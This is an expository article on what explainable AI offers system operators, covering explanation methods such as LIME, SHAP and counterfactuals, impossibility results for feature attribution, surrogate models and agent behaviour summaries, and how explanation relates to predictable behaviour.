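# What explainable AI should do for system operators, and how explanation trades off against predictable behaviour

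## Operators, explanations and the three aims

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs and behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, trace the problem of explanation to the expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s, which applied hand-written knowledge to specialist work in medicine, engineering or geology. These programs could print the chain of reasoning behind a conclusion, but developers often found it hard to read, and the specialists who used the programs did not recognise their own way of reasoning in it. The problem returned in a harder form with the spread of deep neural networks, which learn large sets of numerical weights from data and have no such chain to print.

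People who run AI systems may want an explanation to justify a single output, to learn how the system behaves in general, or to predict what it will do next. But a system may also behave in ways that people can foresee without an explanation. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats predictability as a separate field of study, closely tied to explainability.

### Who the operator is

How good an explanation is depends on who receives it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a machine learning system into six roles. Creators build or own the system. Operators feed it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions based on those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used to train the system, and examiners audit or investigate it. One person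 can hold several roles. For example, a driver using a route-planning app is operator, executor and decision-subject at once. At a bank, by contrast, the employee who deals with customers operates the loan-scoring system, while the senior staff who set the rules for acting on a score are the executors.

In ordinary usage, an operator is the person who runs or supervises an AI system in use, and often fills both of the roles that Tomsett and colleagues call operator and executor. This wider sense suits questions about supervision better, because someone who watches a machine at work usually also has to decide whether to let it continue.

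*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) uses a hiring system that ranks applicants as its running example. People need different explanations of such a system. A rejected applicant wants the reasons for her own result. The developer who has to improve the system needs to know how the code produces the rankings. The hiring manager, who uses the ranking to decide whom to interview, may need to know how the system uses information about applicants in general, at least if the company means to hold the manager accountable for the choice. Interests can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may fear that an applicant who understands the scoring too well will game it.

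Operators have to decide repeatedly, sometimes in seconds, whether to rely on what the system has just produced. An applicant may meet the system only once, and a developer can take it offline and study it for a month. According to Tomsett and colleagues, operators mainly want to be sure that they are giving the system the right data or asking it the right question, and a view of its internals matters to them only where it helps with that. Preece and colleagues, who admit that they may be overgeneralising, similarly suggest that developers tend to care how the system works inside, while users tend to care what it does and does not do. They add that users, unlike developers, theorists and ethicists, mostly do not write the literature on explainability. That may help explain the complaint in *Combining Human-centred Explainability and Explainable AI* (2025) that the methods still serve domain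 experts first and the person using an output in context second.

### What DARPA asked for

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme on explainable AI in May 2017. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a slide presentation for prospective bidders, had already set out what an explainable system should give its user:

- an explanation of individual decisions;
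- an understanding of the system's overall strengths and weaknesses;
- an understanding of how the system will behave in the future.

A further item, how to correct the system's mistakes, appears with "perhaps" in brackets, and the evaluation plan counts it as extra credit. The programme's formal definition of explainable AI, given in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), includes the three main aims but not correction.

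DARPA intended the explanations for an "end user" who depends on the system's decisions, recommendations or actions, a group that included operators. In one of the programme's two test areas, analysts sift through items that a system has flagged in large collections of data. In the other, an operator directs autonomous vehicles through a series of missions, receives an account of their behaviour in an after-action review, and then decides which future tasks to delegate to them. This arrangement works only if explaining the vehicles' past behaviour helps the operator judge what they will do in future, which is a substantial assumption.

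DARPA's evaluation plan listed three separate things to measure in a user: understanding of individual decisions, assessment of the system's strengths and weaknesses, and "what will it do" prediction. Researchers now often measure prediction with simulatability tests, in which a person, or another model standing in for one, tries to predict a system's outputs. The user's questions on Gunning's slides include "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?", but none is directly about what the system will do next.

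### A robot takes a detour

A hypothetical example, adapted from a search-and-rescue scenario in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019), makes the difference between the aims easier to see. A robot is searching a damaged building for injured people while its supervisor follows its progress from outside. Both started with the same floor plan, which shows a short corridor leading to the next room. The robot's sensors detect debris blocking the corridor, so its planning software computes a longer route. The supervisor does not know about the debris and sees the robot turn away from the obvious route. The robot is working correctly, but to the supervisor the detour looks just like a sensor fault or a planning error.

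The robot's interface would explain the individual decision by showing the supervisor that the robot is going round because debris blocks the short corridor. It would convey strengths and weaknesses by showing, for example, that the robot detects solid obstacles well but often misjudges its surroundings in thick smoke. It would convey future behaviour by showing that whenever the robot meets a blocked corridor, it will look for another way before it tries to clear the debris.

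The message about the corridor justifies the robot's turn and corrects the supervisor's map, so the supervisor can expect the robot to avoid the same corridor on the way back. It doesn't help the supervisor predict what the robot will do if a corridor is only half blocked, or if a building has no other route. A supervisor who has watched many earlier missions might know the robot's general rule and still not have foreseen this detour, because they didn't know the corridor was blocked.

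The supervisor relies throughout on a mental model, which is their own picture of how the robot works, when it fails and what it has to work with. Researchers in robot planning call behaviour explicable when it matches what an observer with a given mental model expects. The robot's route would have been explicable if it had cleared the debris and driven down the short corridor, but that would have taken more time and effort.

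### Kinds of explanation

The message about the debris is a local explanation, which accounts for one output. The warning about smoke is part of a global explanation, which describes how the system behaves across many inputs, including where it is strong and weak. DARPA's aim of explaining individual decisions calls for local explanations, and its aim of conveying strengths and weaknesses calls for global ones. Either kind can help operators predict the system's behaviour.

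Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models are readable by design. A small decision tree, for example, is a series of yes-or-no questions that anyone can follow from input to output. According to Preece and colleagues, full transparency of this kind is realistic only for small models such as shallow trees or short rule lists. For models that people cannot read, developers use post-hoc explanations, which other software produces after the decision or apart from it. LIME, a widely used tool, builds a simple approximation of the complex model that covers inputs similar to the one being explained. It can show the result as a saliency map, which marks the regions of an image that counted most towards the output.

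Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, compare post-hoc explanation to fitting a curve. Infinitely many explanations fit a single decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through a single data point. Even an explanation that fits every decision so far may be wrong about others, and in general the only way to find out which ones is to test the system on more cases. This is a serious limitation for operators, because the cases that matter most are often ones nobody has seen yet.

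An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can have either property without the other. Sheh and Monteath point out that a printout of every weight and activation in a neural network is in a sense a true account of its decision, but is useless to a reader for all but trivial problems. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is more worrying. Preece and colleagues warn that a saliency map highlighting the same features a person would have looked at may only confirm what its reader already believed, unless the reader also sees counterfactual inputs, which are changed versions of the input that test how the system's output would change.

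When a service robot has puzzled its user, Sheh and Monteath think it may be better to give a plausible explanation that the user is more likely to understand or accept than the true one, provided that it fits the robot's behaviour in the situations the user is likely to see. They are much stricter about accident investigation, legal compliance and the prediction of critical systems, where people need to know whether an explanation gives the real reason or a rationalisation. End users, however, may be unable to tell which they have been given.

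### Regular behaviour and foreseeable behaviour

People who debate military AI usually demand that it be both predictable and understandable. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes the shared view that AI should do what people expect of it, and for reasons they can understand. A system can meet either demand without meeting the other.

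A system is predictable to an operator to the degree that the operator can correctly foresee what it will do. Predictability therefore depends on the person as well as the machine, and a deterministic system, which always gives the same output for the same input, can still be unpredictable. For example, a deterministic image classifier can switch from a right answer to a wrong one after a change to the picture that a person would hardly notice, and an operator who has watched it succeed all day gets no warning. In a milder case, the search robot's turn surprised its supervisor even though it followed strictly from the robot's map and planning rules.

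Random behaviour can still be partly predictable. If a sensor randomly drops one reading in a hundred, an operator who knows the rate can plan for the loss without knowing which readings will go missing. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability on similar grounds, since a system may fail in a predictable way. Depending on the job, knowing the failure rate may be enough, as it is for someone deciding how many readings to take, or far from enough, as it is for someone about to step into the path of a moving machine.

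Regular behaviour helps because it gives people something to learn from. Speith and colleagues note that a person can learn to predict a system just by watching its inputs and outputs, although in practice accurate prediction often also takes some insight into how its parts work. They also distinguish predicting from assessing, which is the ability to notice that an output is inadequate. A hiring manager may see at once that a ranking is absurd, even if they had no idea the system would produce it.

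Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, point out that researchers in this area use "explicable", "legible", "predictable" and "transparent" with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) defines three of these terms. Legible behaviour reveals the system's goal, explicable behaviour meets the observer's expectations, and predictable behaviour allows an observer who has seen the beginning to work out the rest. By these definitions, the robot's detour was inexplicable when it began but may have become predictable a few seconds later, once the supervisor saw which staircase the robot was heading for.

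### Three meanings of "trade-off"

Writers on explanation and predictability speak of a trade-off between them in three different senses.

In one sense, the trade-off is a choice about how the system should act. It can do what its operator expects, even when that is not its own best plan, or it can follow its best plan, surprise the operator and explain. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) uses the term in this sense. In the damaged building, the robot can clear the short corridor, as its operator expects, or take the detour and send a message explaining why.

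"Trade-off" can also refer to a tension within explanation, because an explanation may convince people without helping them predict what the system will do. A supervisor might accept an explanation of a robot's detour and feel reassured, yet be no better at guessing the robot's next turn.

In its remaining sense, the trade-off is between foreseeable behaviour and performance. A robot that may use only routes its supervisor has approved in advance will cause few surprises, but it may reach some of the injured too late. A similar but better-known graph by Gunning and Aha, which they call "notional", plots the performance of learning techniques against their explainability, with deep learning at the accurate and opaque end and decision trees at the other. That graph concerns how well people can understand a model, which is different from foreseeing its behaviour, since people may be able to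 foresee what a model will do even if they cannot read it.

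## The case for justifying each output

An accuracy figure describes many outputs together, but operators must accept or reject them one at a time. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compares two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Both were right about 87% of the time, so roughly one prediction in eight was wrong. A clinician who knows this still can't tell whether the prediction for her patient is wrong, and an explanation of that prediction might help her find out.

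McDermid and colleagues class clinicians and remote pilots as "expert users", who are not directly affected by a system's predictions but may be legally and morally accountable for acting on them. These users need a local explanation when a prediction arrives so they can decide whether to act on it. If a patient later contests the decision, people will also want a local explanation as evidence.

Predictable behaviour does not remove this need. Even if the clinician knew the software well enough to foresee every recommendation, she would still have to decide whether each one was right for the patient. Predictable software can still be wrong, for example if it always recommends taking patients off the ventilator a day too early.

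*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Even a doctor who knows nothing about machine learning can compare this list with what she knows about flu. The main attraction of justifying single outputs is that it lets operators use the expertise they already have.

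### What a justification has to contain

Zerilli (2022) argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that a brief explanation is often enough for someone to judge whether an automated decision was justified, provided it tracks the system's behaviour. A person who has the explanation must be able to predict outputs for other inputs much better than chance. The explanation doesn't have to describe the system's inner workings.

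Zerilli argues partly from how people judge each other. When a council bans tall buildings, people ask which two or three considerations weighed with the majority and argue about whether they were good ones. They don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains. A machine that takes over a human role should meet the same standard, unless there are special reasons otherwise. Zerilli's favourite case comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who used LIME to show that a network was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Anyone who learns this can dismiss the classification as unjustified without knowing any of the network's weights.

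Zerilli treats prediction as a check on justification, not a rival to it. He reasons that to know why a decision came out as it did, one has to know that the factors cited were really at work, and if they were, they should produce the same result again. On his account, an explanation of one output that is no guide to any other output therefore also fails as a justification. This standard is demanding, but he softens it by asking only that explanations of machines predict as well as the reasons people give for their own decisions, and he concedes that it may be impossible to measure how well those reasons predict.

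McDermid and colleagues seem to disagree with Zerilli, because they deny that explanation methods can justify anything. They argue that a feature has a large weight because it produced accurate results in training, and that only the people who built the system can give good reasons for building it that way. But Zerilli's claim is weaker than it sounds. He means that a justifying explanation lets a person with the relevant knowledge assess the decision, so the operator still has to judge it.

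Sometimes a brief reason is not enough, even for an expert. Zerilli cites a system that associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients with pneumonia more aggressively. A doctor who saw only "asthma" listed as a favourable sign could not have judged whether to accept the prediction. Zerilli also accepts that engineers need a much deeper explanation when a system malfunctions.

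### How LIME explains one output

LIME produces brief reasons like these for any model it can query, without access to the model's internals. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

1. The software translates the input into parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are the words present in it, and for a picture they are patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of the parts removed or greyed out.
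3. It runs every copy through the original model and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the original input.
5. It fits a linear model to these results. A linear model is a simple weighted sum, and the software limits the number of terms so that people can read it.

The weights in the sum are the explanation. A large positive weight on a word means that, among inputs similar to this one, the model's output tends to rise when the word is present.

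Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. An operator who saw that explanation would have good reason to distrust the prediction, despite the classifier's accuracy.

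The method was slow on large models. With 5,000 altered copies, an explanation took under three seconds for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes for one image classified by a large neural network. Those figures are from 2016, but the time needed still rises with the number of copies and the time the model takes to process each one. A long delay matters to an operator who has seconds to decide.

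LIME cannot explain every output. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches will show why, because the colour is everywhere in the picture. And if the model's output changes very irregularly even close to the input, no weighted sum will fit it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the simple model introduces its own uncertainties, which users should not overlook.

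### Shapley values and the machine alarm

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to models through a method called SHAP. The players are the input's features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for that input and a baseline, the output expected without knowing any of the features.

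Suppose an alarm on a factory machine estimates the risk of a breakdown from two signals, heat and vibration. It gives a risk of 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with heat alone, 0.2 with vibration alone and 0.9 with both. The machine is now hot and vibrating, so the alarm shows 0.9. The operator wants to know how much of the rise from 0.1 is due to heat.

How much a signal contributes to the risk depends on the order in which the signals are added. Heat raises the risk by 0.2 if the machine is still, but by 0.7 if it is already vibrating. A signal's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

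| Order of adding the signals | Heat adds | Vibration adds |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, then vibration | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Vibration, then heat | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two shares add up to 0.8, which is exactly the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. For a model with M features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here S runs through every set of the other features, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. With 20 features there are over a million combinations, so software usually estimates the shares. It also needs a definition of "absent" for a feature like age, which every patient has. SHAP averages the model's output over the values the missing feature might have taken.

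Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that take the form of a sum, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the shares add up to the output, an absent feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME with its usual settings lacks the first or the third, and sometimes both. For example, fitting a weighted sum to the alarm's four cases, counted equally, gives heat and vibration the same shares, 0.45 and 0.35, but puts the risk for the hot, vibrating machine at 0.775 instead of the alarm's 0.9.

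Shapley values are a principled way to divide the credit for an output, and someone who has to account for the alarm afterwards could defend them, but they are much less useful for deciding what to do next. An operator who reads "heat: 0.45" may well subtract it from the current risk and expect a risk of 0.45 once the machine has cooled. The alarm will give 0.2. If the rule is to restart production when the risk falls below 0.4, that operator will plan for a long stoppage when cooling the machine would have been enough.

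Although the sum is correct, the forecast is wrong because the two signals interact. Together they add 0.5 more than they would separately, and the Shapley calculation assigns half of that to each. Cooling the machine removes the whole 0.5, including the half assigned to vibration. The explanation does badly by Zerilli's standard, at least for a reader who makes the natural assumption that each share is the effect of removing that signal.

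### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation avoids this mistake by reporting what the model does with a changed input. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the method for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, and discuss how it can help people understand, contest and alter those decisions. Given a preferred output and a measure of the distance between inputs, the software searches for the input closest to the real one for which the model gives that output, and reports how the two inputs differ. In McDermid and colleagues' hospital example, the differences might be the changes in a patient's condition or treatment that would allow a discharge.

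Suppose the machine alarm sounds when the model's risk estimate is above 0.5. The explanation would then be: "If the machine had been cool, the risk would have been 0.2 and the alarm would not have sounded." The operator can rely on this figure because it is the model's own output. The explanation also gives an operator who knows that the heat sensor is broken a reason to overrule the alarm, because it shows that the alarm depended on that sensor.

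Still, the operator learns about only one alternative. Stopping the vibration would also have silenced the alarm, at a risk of 0.3, and counting changed signals does not favour either remedy. Which one the software reports depends on how it measures distance between inputs, and McDermid and colleagues describe the right measure as an open research question. A counterfactual also describes only the model's behaviour, so the alarm's output for a cool machine does not show that it is safe to let this one run while it cools.

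### What the impossibility theorems prove

The problem with the machine alarm extends beyond that example. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, PNAS, 2024) studies methods that give each feature a share of the output and are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is linear if adding two models together also adds their shares, feature by feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

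*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, any method with both properties can do no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

A simplified case with a single feature shows how this can happen. Two alarms measure only temperature. Both output 0.9 at 80 degrees and average 0.1 over the machine's normal temperatures, which stay below 70. Completeness therefore requires both explanations to attribute 0.8 to temperature. Above 80 degrees, the first alarm's output keeps rising, while the second's drops sharply because very high readings in its training data came from broken sensors. An operator who wants to know how two more degrees will change the output gets the same 0.8 from either alarm, so using it to predict the change is no better than guessing. With several features,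 the proof also needs linearity.

The difficulty depends on the model being rich enough to behave one way near the input and another way further away. It would disappear if the operator knew that the model was linear. Lundberg and Lee show that, in a linear model with independent features, a feature's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average. An operator who knows the average can therefore recover the weight and work out the effect of any change.

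The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not that they fail for every model or every question. LIME's weighted sum need not add up to the model's output, and a counterfactual does not divide an output into shares, so the theorem does not directly apply to either, though that is no evidence that they do better. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. The operator with the temperature alarm could enter 82 degrees and see what the model outputs. This is a strong argument for giving operators a "what if" box on the screen, although it helps only with questions they think to ask.

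*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls this result unsurprising, because nobody should expect a linear summary to capture a highly non-linear model. It proves that shares for single features also fail on very simple functions, even with only one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. For the machine alarm, a grouped explanation could list 0.2 for heat, 0.1 for vibration and 0.5 for the two together, and the operator could forecast all four cases correctly. But ten signals make 45 pairs, and a list that long would no longer be brief in Zerilli's sense.

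Some features carry nearly the same information, such as readings from two thermometers on the same casing. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that no ranking of all the features can then be both faithful and stable, and that which thermometer comes first is a coin flip. They recommend averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found comparable instability in practice. The networks were trained on the same data for the same task and differed only in their random starting point. They all performed well, but the heatmaps that explained them had an average correlation of only 0.52.

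This means that a cardiologist's stated reason for a decision could depend on chance differences in training. The heatmaps may still have been faithful, since two networks may rely on different parts of a heartbeat. But they were also vague. When one highlighted the T-wave, a bump in the trace, the reader could not tell whether its height, shape or timing had mattered.

A different result poses a bigger problem for Zerilli's account. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Shapley values, LIME and counterfactuals can all give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with what the model predicts. If the factory's heat sensor also picks up the warmth of the room, for example, the alarm might correct for this by subtracting the room temperature. Room temperature has nothing to do with breakdowns, but an explanation that lists it is faithful because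 the alarm uses it. An operator who reasons as in the wolf case would dismiss room temperature as spurious and reject a sound alarm.

### Explanation or rationalisation

Critics also doubt that an account of LIME's simple model explains the neural network it approximates, an objection that would apply even if the arithmetic never misled anyone. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalisation objection. He quotes Babic and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that post-hoc explanations of medical AI are "fool's gold" and leave people with "ersatz understanding".

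Fleisher restates the objection as an argument with three premises: the explanation model computes a different function from the original; it is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives different outputs; and a model with both defects probably cannot provide significant understanding. He accepts the first two premises and thinks the defects are unavoidable, because a readable model that matched the original everywhere could replace it. Cynthia Rudin, one of the critics he discusses, concludes from this that developers should use a readable model from the start where one is about as accurate.

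Fleisher rejects the third premise. He points out that scientific models misrepresent things on purpose. The ideal gas law falsely treats gas molecules as though they did not interact, yet a student who learns it understands something new about pressure and volume. LIME misrepresents a network in similar ways. It uses a weighted sum that people can follow, and it sets the influence of minor features to zero so readers know they can ignore them. It also focuses on small changes to the input, which are usually the ones people can make.

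Fleisher notes that Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter also compare explanation methods to scientific models, but take the comparison as a reason to doubt that most of the methods give understanding. Whether an approximation gives understanding depends largely on whether users know where it stops working. Scientists know fairly well when the gas law breaks down, but an operator looking at a LIME chart usually does not know how different the next case can be before the chart no longer applies. A single score for the fit does not show that limit.

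Fleisher claims only that nothing in principle rules out understanding. He admits that LIME and SHAP often rank different features as most important for the same output, and that people can manipulate some of these methods. To address these problems, he proposes judging explanation models as we judge scientific models, by their fit with the evidence and their predictive power, among other virtues. His position is close to Zerilli's, since both defend approximate explanations of single outputs and rely on prediction to tell good ones from bad.

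Zerilli and Fleisher disagree more about what an explanation must get right when someone has to answer for a decision. Zerilli imagines a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending from their age and criminal history, which both correlate with race, but does not use race as an input. He says an explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. Fleisher holds that when people are owed reasons, the reasons have to be true. A lender should tell an applicant that her income was too low only if her income drove the decision. A parole officer deciding whether to rely on a score would find the warning about race useful, but would be wrong to tell a court later that the tool had based the score on race.

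## The case for conveying how the system behaves in general

Operators may have to answer for every output but can't study them all. A supervisor with twenty search robots has no time to read explanations from each one, and a clinician has to decide how carefully to check each prediction. On this view, operators mainly need an accurate mental model of where the system succeeds and fails, and they need it before the outputs arrive.

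The ventilator software in the hospital example was wrong about 130 times in 1,000. Suppose that 100 of those errors concern the 150 patients with chronic lung disease. A clinician who knows only the overall accuracy has to treat all 1,000 predictions with the same mild suspicion. If she knows that most of the errors concern lung patients, she can concentrate on those 150 predictions, since fewer than 4% of the others are wrong. She may still want a local explanation for a particular lung patient, but without the general knowledge she would not know which predictions to examine more closely.

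Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, argue that users need to know what a system is for and under what conditions it performs acceptably. They consider trust fragile when it is based only on a good track record, because the user can't tell whether a new case is like the past ones.

### Models that people can read

The most direct way to convey how a system behaves is to build one whose rules people can read. Suppose a warehouse vehicle follows this list, always applying the first rule that fits:

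1. If a person is within three metres, stop.
2. Otherwise, if the floor is wet or the load is over two tonnes, slow to walking pace.
3. Otherwise, drive at normal speed.

An operator can use the list to work out what the vehicle will do in situations that have never come up, and to find faults in advance, such as the lack of any rule about ramps. Similarly, a doctor who could read the whole pneumonia model might notice, before treating anyone, that it counts asthma as a good sign.

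However, operators can only understand a list like this if they understand its inputs. If a neural network detects people, the operator can read the rule but still can't tell when the vehicle will overlook someone crouching behind a pallet. A model can also be too large to understand. A decision tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions in a row can have 1,024 different paths, too many for anyone to keep in mind. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, use trees of different sizes to argue that a transparent model does not always lead to understanding.

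### Fitting a readable surrogate

If a model is too complex to read, developers can build a surrogate, a readable model that imitates it. They run the original on many inputs, record its outputs, and train a small decision tree or rule list to reproduce them. LIME does something similar for inputs close to a single case, but a global surrogate has to cover the whole range of inputs. Gunning and Aha call the general approach "model induction". It was one of DARPA's three strategies for explainable AI, along with readable models and neural networks modified to learn more explainable features.

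The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original. Suppose a neural network now drives the warehouse vehicle, and the rule list is a surrogate for it. The developers take 1,000 recorded situations, 40 of them hazardous, and check whether the network and the list would each stop the vehicle. The network and the list disagree in 50 situations, 30 of them hazardous.

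| Situations | Number | Disagreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 960 | 20 | 97.9% |
| Hazardous | 40 | 30 | 25% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

Despite the list's 95% fidelity, an operator who relied on it in a hazardous situation would be wrong three times out of four, more often than if they had tossed a coin. A surrogate that was wrong about every hazardous situation and right about all the others would have a higher fidelity, 96%, because ordinary situations are 24 times as common.

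Developers can report fidelity separately for hazardous cases, or give those cases more weight when fitting the surrogate, but only for hazards they have already identified. If the two groups counted equally, this list would score only 61%. Adding rules may also improve the fit, but it makes the list longer. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) points to the same conflict between accuracy and readability in simplified models of how agents behave. An operator who relies on a surrogate therefore has to learn both where the network fails and where the surrogate differs from the network.

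### Summarising an agent's behaviour

A robot or a game-playing program makes long series of decisions, and its policy determines which action it takes in each situation. People could learn the policy by watching, but much of what they saw would be dull. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Their algorithm instead selects short clips around the moments when the agent's choice matters most. It measures the importance of a state s as

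I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in that state. Suppose the search robot reaches a junction and values the three corridors at 50, 49 and 48. The importance is 2, so the choice hardly matters. Beside a collapsed staircase, it values its options at 50, 45 and −100, which gives an importance of 150. The algorithm would choose the staircase for the summary.

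Amir and Amir trained three agents to play a Pac-Man game, for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, so they knew which was best. They summarised each agent's play in five clips of 40 steps, taken from 50 simulated games. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a bonus if they picked the better agent.

The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the strongest agent with the weakest, possibly because the strongest took early risks that looked like mistakes. The odds were 2.4 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with randomly chosen clips, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs of agents. A second experiment, with 48 people, found an advantage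 over random clips for all three pairs. It also tested a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids similar clips. The odds of telling the two weaker agents apart were 4.2 times higher with this version than with the basic algorithm. In both experiments, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had chosen correctly.

These results show that summaries help people choose between agents, which is easier than knowing when a particular agent will fail. Summaries based on the importance formula can also omit dangers that the agent misjudges. If the search robot wrongly rates a burnt floor as safe, it will give every route across the floor a similar value, and the summary will leave the floor out. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise important states, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents. They also want summaries to show how likely each situation is, so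 that people don't give too much weight to one dramatic clip.

Later researchers have tried other kinds of summary. *SySLLM* uses a language model to read logs of an agent's behaviour and describe its habits in words. In a study with 192 people, 75.5% thought the text was better than HIGHLIGHTS videos for understanding an agent's overall behaviour. But they were not significantly better at identifying which of three agents a summary described when they had text instead of video. For one agent, the text made them more confident but not significantly more accurate. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) summarises how several agents coordinate. In its study, 20 participants answered questions about the agents' tasks better with these summaries than with a simpler kind.

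Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people which of four goals a Pac-Man agent was pursuing. Participants answered correctly 53% of the time when shown a video of the agent in a similar situation during training, compared with 25% for guessing. They answered correctly 22.5% of the time when shown a saliency map, which marks the parts of the screen that influenced the agent's next move. This suggests that people learn more about an agent's aims from watching it act than from seeing what influenced one move, although they were still wrong almost half the time with the video.

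### Stating known limits

Developers can also tell operators where the system does badly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) uses the term "behavior descriptions" for details of how an AI system performs on particular groups of cases. One for the ventilator software might read, "Two out of three predictions for patients with chronic lung disease are wrong." Developers can write this without examining the model's inner workings. Zhou and Danks think developers who have tested the system properly can find much of what users need in the design documents.

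A warning is useful only if the operator can tell which cases it applies to. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) points out that people and software often see different information. A doctor may know that a patient doesn't take her medicine when the records don't show it, while the software may use trends in measurements that the doctor hasn't seen. A warning about patients whose oxygen levels drifted overnight won't help a doctor whose screen shows only the latest reading.

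### Learning the error boundary

Bansal and colleagues use the term "error boundary" for the division between the inputs a system gets right and those it gets wrong. The system's decision boundary, by contrast, divides inputs by the answer it gives. The warehouse rule list shows the operator when the vehicle will stop, but not when stopping is a mistake.

To find out what makes an error boundary easy to learn, the researchers paid people to play a game. Objects passed along an assembly line, and a system called Marvin advised whether each was defective. Participants earned 4 cents if they accepted correct advice and lost 16 cents if they accepted wrong advice. They could also press a button that computed the right answer, but this earned nothing. The right answers followed a random rule, so participants could not judge the objects themselves and could do well only by learning when Marvin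 made mistakes.

In one version of the game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One participant first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and realised only after further losses that colour made no difference. Participants earned more when Marvin's errors followed one rule, such as "red and square", than when they followed either of two rules. They generally earned less when the objects had more features. But when the number of features was fixed, they earned more if a single rule had more conditions, which the researchers attribute to the errors being more specific.

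Random errors made the boundary harder to learn. When Marvin was wrong on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and none of the others, participants' decisions still improved with practice. When it was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, the share of correct decisions stayed close to 50%.

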